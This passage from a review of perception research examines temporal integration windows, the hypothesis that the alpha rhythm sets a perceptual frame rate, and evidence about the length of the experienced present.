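
| Shifts in the stream | Direction to report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left at 0 ms, right at 330 ms | The later one | About chance |
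| Left at 0 ms, right at 490 ms | The later one | Correct about 73% of the time |
| Left at 0 ms, right at 330 ms, left at 490 ms | The first one | Close to chance |
| Left at 0 ms, right at 330 ms, left at 490 ms | The last one | Clearly above chance |

The shifts at 0 and 330 milliseconds combined, but the shift at 490 milliseconds stayed separate, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second shift and was also nearer to it on the screen. A sliding window long enough to combine the first two shifts should have combined the last two as well. Fixed windows can explain the result, because a boundary at around 450 milliseconds puts the last shift in a new window.

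Other versions of the experiment support this reading. When the central line was straight, people could separately report opposite shifts at 330 and 490 milliseconds, so the window seems to begin with the stream rather than with the first shift. In a longer stream with three shifts before 450 milliseconds and three after, shifts combined within each group but not between the groups.

Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues built a computer model in which a separate store collects evidence from each line. While the line is visible, the stored evidence E changes according to

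dE/dt = −E/τ + s(t)

where s(t) is +1 for a shift in one direction, −1 for the other and 0 for a straight line. The constant τ determines how quickly evidence leaks away. When the line disappears, its store holds the final value. At a read-out time, which the modellers usually set to 425 milliseconds, the model adds the stores together and passes the total to a decision network. The shifts at 0 and 330 milliseconds contribute equal and opposite amounts, so the network has to guess. The shift at 490 milliseconds arrives too late to affect that total. The model reproduces the results, but its designers put the boundary in by hand, so its success does not explain why a boundary should exist.

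The experiment with three shifts is also limited by its sample. It had 11 participants, and the experimenters excluded two who did not show the expected combination at 330 milliseconds and separation at 490. The test needed people who showed both, but excluding the others makes the boundary look more universal than it was. Participants also had to choose left or right, so chance performance might mean that they saw a straight line, or that one shift dominated on some trials and the other on the rest.

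White points out that the widely quoted 450 milliseconds was the longest value for any individual. The shortest was 290 milliseconds and the average about 370. He also notes that windows differ considerably between tasks. People can read a word if its letters all appear within 80 milliseconds, and they can combine the corners of a square across 240 milliseconds. They can sometimes identify a letter from two sets of dots 500 milliseconds apart. White concludes that the brain runs many integration processes, and that the result of each becomes conscious when that process finishes. This variety rules out a universal frame of 400 milliseconds. The two-stage model allows windows to vary in length, but such variety still makes it less plausible that all the features of a scene become conscious together.

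### Snapshots ten times a second

Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist who favours discrete perception, thinks two updates a second are too few. In a review for *Inference* (2022), he argues for about ten updates a second, possibly paced by the brain's alpha rhythm. People often make decisions within about 300 milliseconds of a stimulus, so if percepts took 500 milliseconds to form, most decisions would be unconscious.

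VanRullen suggests that people in the sequential metacontrast experiments might consciously see each shift and then lose it. The brain takes 300 to 500 milliseconds to secure a percept in working memory, and a new event during that time could overwrite it. In support, he cites an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and most did not notice when the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. But failing to connect a photograph with an earlier choice differs from losing a percept within half a second.

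One proposed model has three stages. An unconscious store collects all the input. Phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself, then updates about ten times a second, while access consciousness, the information available for reasoning and report, updates about twice a second. As VanRullen notes, Herzog's group concedes that it cannot rule out brief experiences that people cannot remember or report. This matters because almost every experiment on the subject relies on reports.

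Some motion illusions also suggest a faster rate. When a light flashes beside a moving object, the object appears to be ahead of the flash. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences of Discrete Sampling in the Visual System* (2018) accounts for this with a model in which perceptual moments last 100 to 150 milliseconds. In the model, the visual system registers only the position a moving object has at the end of each moment. If a moment lasts 120 milliseconds and flashes occur at random within it, the object will seem 60 milliseconds ahead on average. But the illusion could also occur if perception is continuous, for instance if the brain processes moving objects faster than flashes.

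The wagon-wheel illusion once looked like more direct evidence. In films, a wheel can seem to turn backwards because the camera records it only at intervals. Suppose its spokes are 45 degrees apart and it turns 40 degrees between frames. Each spoke lands just short of where the next one was, so the wheel seems to have turned back by 5 degrees. In 1996, Dale Purves and colleagues reported that people sometimes see such reversals in steady light, without a camera. One would expect this if the brain took snapshots.

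Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman offered a different explanation in 2004. They showed people two moving patterns at once. If the brain took snapshots of the whole scene, both patterns should reverse together, but people usually saw one reverse without the other. They proposed that detectors for opposite directions of motion compete, and that a repeating pattern weakly stimulates the detectors for the wrong direction. Occasionally the response of those detectors dominates and the motion seems to reverse, much as a drawing of a cube can suddenly seem to face the other way. In 2014, Levichkina and colleagues found that the illusion depended on how close together the repeated elements were, not on how often they passed. The illusion in steady light therefore gives little support to snapshots of the whole visual field, though separate parts of the visual system could still sample at different times.

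### Interrupting and recording a window

If a window begins when a stream appears, another event might close it early. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) tested this in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* by interfering with the moving streams in three ways.

They first flashed a square before the stream began, to see whether it would start a window that continued into the stream. The flash had no measurable effect on how the shifts combined. Next they showed a large ring during the stream, and the shifts before and after it still cancelled. Finally, they removed three consecutive lines from the stream. Earlier work had shown that such a gap prevents shifts on either side of it from combining. If the gap also started a new window, shifts at about 330 and 490 milliseconds should have fallen into the same window and combined. But the 12 participants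 could still report the last shift about as well as without a gap.

Vogelsang and colleagues conclude that a processing window can stay open even when the brain treats its contents as separate objects. This would fit everyday vision, where someone may see two cars at once without blending their movements. However, they base this conclusion on finding no differences, and with 12 participants they could have missed a modest effect of the gap. The flash result could also mean either that the stream started a new window or that the flash started one much shorter or longer than usual.

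In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) looked for the two stages in electrical recordings from the scalps of 18 people. When a stream contained two opposite shifts, participants answered at chance. Yet a computer program could use the recordings to distinguish these streams from ones with only straight lines, and even to identify which line contained the second shift. The brain had therefore kept information about individual shifts that participants could not report.

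The recordings also showed that brain activity was strongest first at the back of the head and then farther forward, over the parietal region. The later pattern differed between correct and incorrect answers, as expected if it is related to what people saw. But similar activity can reflect decisions made after perception, and Menétrey and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the exact moment of consciousness.

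The timing of this change complicates the idea that the window opens when the stream starts. For single shifts at 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds, the change came at about 360, 460 and 570 milliseconds, so it seemed to follow each shift by a similar delay. If the read-out happened at a fixed time after the start of the stream, the change should have come at the same time in all three cases. Menétrey and colleagues suggest that a shift may start its own window, although in the 2019 experiments the window appeared to start with the stream. The streams in the new study were much shorter, and their end may also have affected when the brain settled on an interpretation.

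### Steps in content and gaps in consciousness

Even if perception proceeds in steps, consciousness need not switch off between them. Herzog and colleagues compare perception to a "sample and hold" electronic circuit, which measures a changing signal and keeps the result until the next measurement. A digital watch works similarly. Its quartz crystal vibrates many times a second, but the display shows 23:07 for a whole minute, without going blank, before it changes to 23:08.

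A percept could remain until the next replaces it, so that a person is conscious without interruption but the content changes only now and then. Or each percept could last for an instant, with no experience until the next. The two-stage model allows either. In both cases the person could report continuous motion, because motion would be part of what each percept represents. Reports about the content therefore cannot show which is correct, and anyone who wants to measure how long an experience feels by counting frames would need to know.

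There may not be a single sequence of frames. An awake person sees, hears and feels many things at once, and Fekete and colleagues doubt that all of these update together. If ten kinds of content each changed 2.5 times a second at unrelated times, something in experience would change every 40 milliseconds on average. It would then be hard to say how the whole differs from a continuous stream. *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* (2025), a study of how flicker affects visual awareness, also leaves open whether experience comes at the end of an unconscious buffer or extends over time.

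### What determines the length of a window

An integration window might close after a certain number of milliseconds or stimuli, or when the brain finishes processing. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*.

The researchers shortened the blank interval between lines from about 21 to 4 milliseconds, so that more lines appeared in the same time. If a window held about ten lines, it should now have closed after some 275 milliseconds instead of 425. It did not, and elapsed time predicted the results better than the number of lines. A shift about 350 milliseconds into the fast stream, opposite to the first shift, determined 59 per cent of answers. This was close to the 57 per cent for a shift at about the same time in the ordinary stream,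 whereas a shift on the same numbered line in the ordinary stream, which came later, determined 72 per cent.

Vogelsang and colleagues describe this as dependence on "absolute time", but they mean milliseconds as opposed to lines. The stimulus ran faster while the participants' brains kept their usual speed, so the relative-timescale view also predicts that a window set by the brain's own pace would keep its length.

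Another of their experiments gave the brain more to process by adding two opposite shifts early in the stream, which should have cancelled each other out. Among 11 participants, answers then switched to the late shift more gradually as it was delayed, which suggests that the window had lengthened. Spreading the evidence for the first shift across three lines had no clear effect, so the window apparently does not close as soon as the brain has enough evidence for a decision.

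The effect of load counts against a timer with one fixed setting and fits the idea that a percept forms when processing settles. But Vogelsang and colleagues also found a minimum of roughly 350 milliseconds, even for the simpler displays. Processing may always take at least that long, or the brain may adjust a timer according to how difficult it expects the task to be. Participants saw many similar streams in a row, so they could have learned what to expect.

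If the whole brain sped up uniformly, either mechanism would speed up with it, and the window would shrink in proportion. The 2019 computer model behaves this way if its inputs, leak and read-out all speed up together. The window could keep its length only if something other than the speed of neural processing fixed it. Experiments that change only the stimulus or the task cannot test whether that is so.

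## Recordings and stimulation of brain rhythms

If the speed of neural processing sets the length of a perceptual window, people whose relevant processes run faster should have shorter windows. Researchers have looked for this mainly in the alpha rhythm, a rise and fall in the brain's electrical activity 8 to 12 times a second (8 to 12 hertz). Electrodes on the scalp pick it up most strongly over the visual areas at the back of the head. One cycle lasts 83 to 125 milliseconds, which is close to the length of several of the shorter windows in vision. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, suspected that the rhythm paced some kind of scanning process. The modern hypothesis, which VanRullen reviewed in 2016, is that each alpha cycle is one frame of perception.

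### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose that each alpha cycle lasts T milliseconds and that flashes within the same cycle look like one. Two very brief flashes come g milliseconds apart, where g is less than T, and the cycles have no fixed relation to the flashes. The probability that a boundary between cycles falls between the two flashes is then

P = g/T

At a gap of 50 milliseconds, someone with a 9-hertz rhythm would see two flashes 45 per cent of the time, and someone with a 12-hertz rhythm 60 per cent of the time. The gap needed for a given success rate P is P times the length of the cycle, so the threshold should be a quarter lower for the person with the 12-hertz rhythm. The threshold should also vary with cycle length within one person, whose alpha rhythm speeds up and slows down slightly from moment to moment. If the threshold were a fixed number of milliseconds, the speed of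 alpha would make no difference.

### Comparisons between people

Samaha and Postle (2015), in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, tested the prediction with two 40-millisecond flashes separated by a blank gap of 10 to 50 milliseconds. On other trials they showed a single flash as long as the whole pair, so that people could not judge by total duration. Among the 20 people analysed, those with faster alpha needed shorter gaps to tell two flashes from one. The correlation between alpha speed and the gap needed was −0.50 for alpha recorded with the eyes closed and −0.61 for alpha just before the flashes. Tired participants needed longer gaps, but the relation remained after Samaha and Postle controlled for fatigue and age.

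The same pattern appears when sound affects vision. If two beeps accompany a single flash, people often see two flashes, provided the beeps come within about 100 milliseconds of each other. Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015) tested 22 people in *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception* and found that those with longer alpha cycles saw the illusion at longer gaps between the beeps, with a correlation of 0.70. The speeds of other brain rhythms did not predict the illusion. Kristofferson had found something similar in 1967, when 8 people and then 13 judged whether a light and a sound ended together. Their thresholds correlated with alpha cycle length at 0.64 and 0.74.

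Samaha and Romei (2024), in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, combined 27 such experiments on vision, or on vision and hearing together. They estimated the correlation at 0.46 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.53), which means that alpha speed accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. All 27 results were in the predicted direction.

Samaha and Romei had each co-written one of the main positive studies, but they also tried analyses less favourable to the hypothesis. Leaving out four studies that had compared many electrodes hardly changed the result. Counting all 75 reported correlations separately, instead of averaging them within each experiment, reduced the estimate to 0.31, although 27 of the 75 came from a single study with mostly null results. A few unusually strong correlations suggest some publication bias. Samaha and Romei calculate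 that it would take more than a hundred unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to make the overall effect negligible.

Three of the studies combined data from healthy people and patients with hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The disorder slows alpha and lowers the flicker-fusion frequency, so it could produce a correlation between the two even if neither affected the other.

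*Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues, 2026) extends the correlation to touch combined with vision. The study used the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is their own because they see it touched while they feel touches on their hidden real hand. Among 46 people, those with slower alpha tolerated longer delays between the two touches before the illusion faded, with a correlation of about −0.65. Alpha speed also predicted how well people could judge whether the touches were simultaneous.

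### Null results

The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding within and across the senses* (Buergers and Noppeney, 2022). Over several days, 20 people saw one or two flashes, accompanied by no sound, one sound or two sounds. Alpha frequency did not predict how well they could tell one flash from two or any general tendency to answer "two", either between people or from moment to moment within each person.

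Samaha and Romei raise several objections. The flashes appeared 15 degrees left of where people were looking, near the average position of the left eye's blind spot, so some participants may have seen them with only one eye. In one condition with sound, 7 of 19 people had thresholds at the longest gap tested, 223 milliseconds. Thresholds from different procedures also agreed poorly, and an unreliable measure is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. Many of the correlations were in the predicted direction but too weak to be statistically significant.

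These objections weaken the comparison between people, for which 20 is a small sample anyway. Samaha and Romei calculate that a study needs about 45 people to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.46. The objections explain the null result within people less convincingly, because each participant completed many trials.

Other researchers have replicated the original two-flash result. Gray and Emmanouil did so in 2020 with the same stimuli and 31 people, but the correlation was no longer significant when they surrounded the flashes with a high-contrast ring. Deodato and Melcher found the correlation in 38 people, and it was clearer when they gave less weight to participants with noisy answers. However, the critical review *Alpha oscillations and temporal binding windows in perception* finds that methods of analysis vary widely between studies. A large replication that fixed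 the task, electrodes and exclusion rules in advance would be more informative than another average of existing results.

The hypothesis also predicts some other effects poorly. If discrete frames cause the flash-lag illusion and each frame is one alpha cycle, the moving object should appear ahead by half a cycle on average, or about 59 milliseconds for someone with 8.5-hertz alpha and 43 milliseconds for someone with 11.5-hertz alpha. Yet *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion‐Position Illusions* found no sign that alpha frequency explains differences between people in illusions of this kind.

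A touch-only version of the double-flash illusion correlates with the faster beta rhythm (roughly 15 to 30 hertz), not with alpha. But *Beyond the Peak* found that the beta rhythm did not predict how well people could separate two touches. If brain rhythms set frames, different senses apparently use different rhythms.

### Frames or changes in sensitivity

Alpha could correlate with thresholds even if perception doesn't come in frames, because the visual cortex also becomes more and less responsive over the alpha cycle. If the second flash arrives when the cortex is less responsive, a person may miss it and report one flash. Samaha and Postle point out that they could not tell a missed flash from a fused one because their flashes were identical. They suggest using two striped patterns with different orientations. People should see a grid if the patterns fuse, and stripes in a single direction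 if they miss one.

The phase of the alpha cycle, meaning its position when a stimulus arrives, matters on either account. In *The phase of pre-stimulus alpha oscillations influences the visual perception of stimulus timing*, Milton and Pleydell-Pearce (2016) found that people more often judged two stimuli as not simultaneous when the stimuli followed certain phases. Milton and Pleydell-Pearce leave open whether this happened because a frame boundary fell between the stimuli or because the brain was responding more strongly at the time.

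Faster alpha also helps with tasks that involve no judgement of timing. In *Alpha frequency shapes perceptual sensitivity by modulating optimal phase likelihood*, Romei and Tarasi (2026) analysed data from 116 people who had to say whether a checkerboard, shown for 59 milliseconds, contained faint grey circles. People were right on 76 per cent of trials when their alpha had just been relatively fast and on 72 per cent when it had been relatively slow. Romei and Tarasi suggest that a faster rhythm goes through more of its cycle while the stimulus is visible and so is more likely to reach a favourable phase. In 59 milliseconds, a 10-hertz rhythm completes 59 per cent of a cycle and a 12-hertz rhythm 71 per cent.

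But the changes within each person were tiny. Alpha averaged 11.35 hertz before correct answers and 11.30 hertz before mistakes, a difference of 0.4 milliseconds per cycle. That would hardly affect a frame, and would raise the share of the cycle completed during the stimulus only from 66.7 to 67.0 per cent. Samaha and Postle, who found a similarly small change, suggest that scalp recordings mix signals from the relevant neurons with those from many others, and so understate the change in the relevant ones. Alternatively, alpha speed may only be a sign of something else that affects performance, such as engagement in the task.

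Effects at longer intervals are another problem for the idea that perception comes in frames. If each alpha cycle is one frame, alpha speed should stop mattering once two stimuli are more than a cycle apart. In *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024) tested 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia on a task in which a later image makes an earlier one hard to see. Their results suggest that alpha speed also matters at longer intervals. In the rubber hand experiment, the delays rose to 400 milliseconds in steps of 100, so even the shortest was about a full cycle. The model that D'Angelo and colleagues fitted to their data links alpha speed to how uncertain the brain is about the delay. A slower rhythm could widen the integration window by increasing this uncertainty, without dividing perception into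 frames.

### Changing the rhythm with electric current

To test whether alpha affects the integration window, experimenters have tried to change alpha's speed. In transcranial alternating current stimulation, they pass a weak current, alternating at a chosen frequency, between electrodes on the scalp, hoping that the brain's rhythm will synchronize with it.

Cecere and colleagues stimulated 12 people with electric current at their own alpha frequency and at frequencies 2 hertz above and below it, and measured the window for the double-flash illusion at each frequency. The table compares the results with the cycle lengths expected in someone whose alpha rhythm normally runs at 10 hertz, if the rhythm fully matched the frequency of the current.

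| Frequency of the current | Expected alpha cycle | Measured average window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hertz slower than the person's own alpha | 125 ms | 106.4 ms |
| The person's own alpha | 100 ms | 97.9 ms |
| 2 hertz faster than the person's own alpha | 83 ms | 92.7 ms |

The window moved in the predicted direction both times, but by 14 milliseconds in total, about a third of the 42 expected. Either the current changed the rhythm only a little, or the window depends only partly on the rhythm. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also had few participants and used one-tailed statistical tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant.

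Minami and Amano (2017) showed people an illusion in which a moving border seems to jitter. The rate of the jitter closely matched the viewer's alpha frequency, with a correlation of about 0.8, and electrical stimulation above or below that frequency made the jitter faster or slower. *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception* (Ronconi, Busch and Melcher, 2018) reports an experiment that used rhythmic lights and sounds instead of electrical current. Afterwards, people's accuracy at combining or separating stimuli rose and fell faster if the lights and sounds had been faster.

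However, it is doubtful whether the current changes the speed of alpha. A 12-hertz current does not necessarily produce a 12-hertz brain rhythm, and because the current disturbs scalp recordings made during stimulation, experimenters often have to infer the change from behaviour. In *Frequency-specific transcranial neuromodulation of alpha power alters visuospatial attention performance*, stimulation at people's own alpha frequency affected their attention and the strength of their alpha, but stimulation 2 hertz above or below it did not. The study did not measure perceptual windows, but its results cast doubt on the assumption that the brain follows a current 2 hertz away from its natural rhythm.

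Stimulation can also affect perception without changing the rhythm's speed. *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion* reports that stimulation at people's own alpha frequency, which should leave the length of a cycle unchanged, affected a postdictive illusion.

Recordings from more than 2,000 people suggest that alpha may be a mixture of three stable components from different parts of the brain rather than a single rhythm (Pascucci, 2026, *The compositional nature of the human alpha rhythm*). A person's alpha frequency would then depend on how strong each component is. Someone with "fast alpha" might have a stronger fast component rather than a single rhythm that runs faster, and an applied current could shift the measured frequency by changing the mixture.

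### Alpha and judged duration

If alpha works as a clock, it might also affect how long things seem to last. In *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020) had 18 people learn a standard interval and then judge other intervals while receiving current at their own alpha frequency or 2 hertz above or below it. The higher the frequency, the longer people judged the intervals to be.

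Mioni and colleagues compare this to a change in clock speed. Suppose a person's brain counts alpha cycles and the standard interval lasted ten cycles. If the rhythm speeds up by a fifth, the same interval now contains twelve cycles and seems too long. The effect depends on the person learning the standard at one speed and judging at another. Someone whose alpha had always been that fast would have learned the standard as twelve cycles and would judge it correctly. Someone whose whole brain and surroundings had sped up together would also judge it correctly.

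A person with permanently fast alpha should therefore not overestimate durations, but might distinguish them more finely, as a ruler with closer marks allows finer measurements. Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, found that alpha speed predicted how sensitive 55 people were to differences in duration, using intervals from about a tenth of a second to just over a second. The evidence from stimulation is weaker. Mokhtarinejad, Tavakoli and Ghaderi (2024), in *Exploring the correlation and causation between alpha oscillations and one-second time perception*, found that alpha frequency correlated with the precision of people's one-second judgements, but that stimulation had no significant effect on those judgements. All these experiments measured judged duration, and a person could count more alpha cycles and call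 an interval longer without it feeling any longer.

### Fast alpha in a brain of ordinary speed

People's alpha rhythms differ in speed, which provides a small natural experiment on the supposed frame rate. In Samaha and Postle's sample, alpha ranged from about 8.5 to 11.5 hertz, so the fastest rhythm was about a third faster than the slowest. If temporal resolution follows the rhythm, the window depends on a neural rate rather than a fixed number of milliseconds. The correlations support this for some windows in vision and in vision combined with hearing, but they do not establish that a window shrinks in proportion to the cycle. If the null results are right, alpha is a poor candidate for a clock of consciousness, though some other neural process could still set the window.

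A person with a fast alpha rhythm does not have a uniformly faster brain. Morrow, Dou and Samaha (2023), in *Individual alpha frequency appears unrelated to the latency of early visual responses*, found that signals did not seem to reach the visual cortex any sooner in such people. *Visual Perception and Visuomotor Reaction Speed Are Independent of the Individual Alpha Frequency* reports no relation between alpha frequency and how fast people react to what they see. Alpha frequency also depends on the task. In several experiments, alpha slowed when people had to combine stimuli and sped up when they had to separate them, even though the stimuli were the same. One process therefore changes speed relative to the others, which would not happen if the whole brain sped up uniformly.

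The absolute-timescale view is compatible with either outcome. A supporter could accept that windows follow alpha and still hold that experience needs a window of, say, at least 50 milliseconds. Everyone in these experiments has alpha cycles much longer than that, so the experiments did not test what would happen below it.

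## Studies of a present lasting several seconds

Most of the windows in the experiments so far last less than half a second. Estimates of the specious present are generally longer, but they range from about 0.3 seconds, suggested by the philosopher Galen Strawson, to the dozen seconds James suggested in *The Principles of Psychology*. *Lost in time* (Pöppel, 2004) gives the best-known modern figure, 2 to 3 seconds.

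| Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| William James | Up to about 12 s | How many beats people could take in as a group |
| Paul Fraisse | Up to about 5 s | A review of research on the perception of duration |
| Ernst Pöppel | 2 to 3 s | Many experiments on timing, perception and action |
| Michael Lockwood | 1 to 1.5 s | Reflection on experience |
| Vittorio Benussi | 0.75 s | Experiments with briefly displayed images |
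| Barry Dainton | 0.5 s or less | Reflection on experience |
| Galen Strawson | About 0.3 s | Reflection on experience |

### How the figures arose

James relied on experiments by Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, and Wundt's student Dietze. Wundt found that people could grasp 12 beats as a single group if the beats came 0.3 to 0.5 seconds apart, for a total of 3.6 to 6 seconds. Dietze's listeners could group 40 beats at intervals of 0.18 to 0.3 seconds. James multiplied 40 by 0.3 and got 12 seconds, which he took as the length of the clear centre of a present with vaguer edges.

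At Dietze's fastest pace, however, the same 40 beats take only 7.2 seconds. Listeners also reached 40 only by mentally dividing the beats into groups of five or eight. When they only paired the beats, they managed 16 beats, lasting at most 4.8 seconds. The limit therefore depended on how people organised the beats, as well as on time. Dietze tested whether people could recognise a series when they heard it again, which a person can do without still hearing the first beat as present when the last one sounds.

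Benussi, an early twentieth-century psychologist, came closer to the philosophers' question because he looked for the longest change that a person can experience as a whole. His figure was 0.75 seconds, but the same figure also came from earlier, less relevant experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J.D. Mabbott complained in 1951 that philosophers quoted 0.75 seconds as the measured length of the present, when it came largely from 1880s experiments that tested which intervals people estimate most accurately. James lists seven such results, of which five lie between 0.71 and 0.75 seconds and the other two are 0.35 and 0.40. A person could judge an interval accurately without experiencing all of it at once. Mabbott adds that later researchers failed to replicate the findings.

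Dainton proposes a rough way to better estimate how long the experienced present lasts. People could listen to a three-second burst of noise and say how long their present is compared with it. If most said "about half", the present would last about 1.5 seconds. This assumes that people can tell where their present ends. Dainton's own estimate has varied somewhat, and Arstila (2023), in *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, cites him as estimating half a second to a second.

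### Pöppel's three-second window

Pöppel holds that the brain automatically combines events into units of 2 to 3 seconds, whatever the events are. Each unit would keep a percept or thought stable and then let a new one replace it. He argues that similar durations in very different experiments probably reflect a universal mechanism.

White (2017), in *The three-second "subjective present"*, examined the experiments that Pöppel and the psychologist Marc Wittmann had cited as evidence for a window of about three seconds. White reasoned that a general window should operate automatically and have a similar length in different kinds of task, and that these tasks should involve integration and not just timing or memory. He allowed some leeway around three seconds, but noted that a claim is hard to refute if it allows too wide a range. Montemayor and Wittmann, for example, accept anything from 0.3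 to 3 seconds.

### Reproducing a duration

In duration reproduction tasks, a person hears a tone or sees a light and then tries to match its length, for instance by holding down a button. Pöppel reports that people do this accurately up to 2 or 3 seconds but reproduce longer durations as too short. He infers that people can experience a short interval as a whole, but not a longer one.

White finds no clear break at three seconds in the studies Pöppel cites, only an error that grows steadily with duration. An experiment by Woodrow (1930) provides better evidence of a break. The variability of people's reproductions stayed at 8 to 10 per cent of the duration up to 2 seconds, then jumped to 16 or 17 per cent, and people said that the longer durations felt like guesswork. Ulbrich and colleagues (2007) had people reproduce durations while doing a second task. Those with better working memory,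 the limited store for keeping information in mind, reproduced 4- and 5-second sounds more accurately than others but had no advantage at shorter durations, as one would expect if an automatic process handled the shorter ones. But three other teams found that a second task disrupted timing at 1.5 or 2 seconds about as much as at longer durations.

Pöppel also emphasises that people neither overestimate nor underestimate intervals of about three seconds. He accepts that such a neutral point can arise because people adapt to the durations in an experiment, in which case it falls at the geometric mean of those durations (the nth root of the product of n durations). He treats the three-second point as an exception. Yet several of the supporting experiments used durations from 1 to 5.5 seconds in half-second steps, whose geometric mean is 2.9 seconds, so adaptation alone would put the neutral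 point almost exactly where Pöppel's theory does.

In *The temporal transition zone*, Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2024) varied the pause before people reproduced a duration. Reproductions grew longer as the pause increased to about 3 seconds, and levelled off once it exceeded 4 seconds. A remembered duration apparently changes during the first few seconds, but this does not imply that people still experience the original stimulus as present.

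The whole method has the same problem, because it measures how long people judge something to last. If the brain has a clock that counts pulses, a person could match the length of a three-second tone without ever experiencing its beginning and end together.

### Grouping the clicks of a metronome

People who listen to identical, evenly spaced clicks tend to hear some as accented, so that the clicks form groups. Pöppel cites Wundt's finding that a group can last no more than about 2.5 seconds. When clicks are 5 seconds apart, people cannot group them.

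This evidence is more relevant, because the listener hears the clicks as belonging together. Pöppel reports that some patients with damage to the left frontal part of the brain lose this impression and have to count the clicks instead. But the duration of a group is not constant. In 1996, Szelag and colleagues asked people how many beats they could combine. At one beat a second, the groups averaged about three beats and lasted 2.9 seconds. At five beats a second, people combined about five beats, which took only 1 second, although a three-second window would have held fifteen.

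Individual results at the slow pace ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 seconds. Other experimenters have measured how far apart beats can be before grouping fails. Bolton found a limit of about 1.6 seconds in 1894, and in 2015 Bååth found that people grouped beats on fewer than half of trials once the gap reached 1.5 seconds. White is impressed by this agreement across a century, but thinks the limit may come from the auditory system. A regular beat may strengthen brain rhythms of a similar period, and grouping would fail when the beat is slower than the slowest of these rhythms. A listener can also hear a beat as part of a group after the group's first beat has stopped seeming present, just as they can recognise the last word of a sentence as its ending after the first word has gone.

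### Reversals of ambiguous figures

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that a viewer sees from one angle, then from another, though the drawing does not change. Pöppel says that these reversals occur about every three seconds, and that the same happens with sounds. Someone who hears the syllables "ku-ba-ku" repeated hears "kuba" for a while and then "baku". He suggests that the brain looks for something new at the end of each window, and that an ambiguous stimulus reveals this.

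In the experiments White collected, the average time between reversals of the cube ranged from 4.4 to 7.5 seconds. *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements* (2020) cites lower averages, from 2 to 3.2 seconds. The intervals also vary widely within an experiment. In one, most lasted 2 to 4 seconds, but a tail of longer intervals raised the average well above 4 seconds.

The way experimenters present the cube also affects how long each view lasts. In 1966, Orbach and colleagues made it flash on and off. With blank gaps of 10 milliseconds, each view lasted 4.3 seconds on average. The average fell to 1.6 seconds with gaps of 200 milliseconds and rose to 12.5 seconds with gaps of 800 milliseconds. Viewers can also prolong one view by attending to it. People who see the cube reverse quickly do not tend to hear ambiguous speech reverse quickly, which suggests that the two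 do not share a timer. White favours a more specific explanation, that the neurons supporting one view gradually tire until those supporting the other take over.

Even perfectly regular reversals would be weak evidence about the specious present, because they would show only how long an interpretation lasts. Someone who sees a drawing as a cube facing left for five seconds does not necessarily experience those five seconds together.

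### Embraces, chewing and speech

Pöppel's evidence from everyday behaviour began with films of people from several cultures, including Europeans, Trobriand Islanders and the Yanomami of the Amazon. Schleidt and colleagues timed actions such as chopping, peeling and pouring, and found that they most often lasted 2 to 3 seconds, though some lasted 9 or more. Other researchers have reported units of similar length in the movements of non-human mammals. Nagy (2011) timed spontaneous embraces in footage of the Beijing Olympics and found that they lasted 3.17 seconds on average. Competitors embraced each other for an average of 1.81 seconds and their coaches for 3.77.

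The results depend heavily on how researchers decide where an action ends. Two teams measured bursts of chewing. One treated a pause of at least 1.5 seconds as the end of a burst and found that bursts lasted 2.9 seconds on average. The other required a pause of 2 seconds and found an average of 13 seconds. Kien and Kemp divided speech into phrases using three different minimum pauses. With a minimum of about a quarter of a second, the most common phrases lasted less than a second. With a minimum of one second, phrases of 8 to 10 seconds were as common as those under 2, and phrases of 2 to 3 seconds seemed less common than usual.

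White adds that Schleidt and colleagues knew the hypothesis when they identified the units, and left out eating, working and ritual dances because of "probable outside influences". He argues that if people perceived behaviour in three-second units, they should also divide it that way when they watch it. In studies where viewers marked the smallest meaningful units in a film, the average unit length ranged from 3.5 to 19.1 seconds.

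These durations have little connection with the experienced present. An embrace ends when two people let go, and someone peeling a branch stops when the bark breaks.

### Tapping, brain responses and scrambled films

People can tap along with a beat, usually slightly ahead of it, but when the beats are several seconds apart they often wait for each one and then react. Pöppel takes this as another sign of the window. However, Repp and Doggett (2007) found that people could keep predicting a slow beat if told to, and that their timing became less regular only gradually as the beats got further apart. The switch to reacting therefore seems to be a choice people make when prediction gets difficult.

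Pöppel also cites the brain's response to an unexpected sound in a repetitive series. Sams and colleagues (1993) found that this response was strongest when sounds came 3 seconds apart, but it also occurred at intervals of up to 9 seconds. They concluded that the brain's memory for the sounds lasts about 10 seconds. They attributed the peak at 3 seconds to the time between unexpected sounds, which was much longer than 3 seconds.

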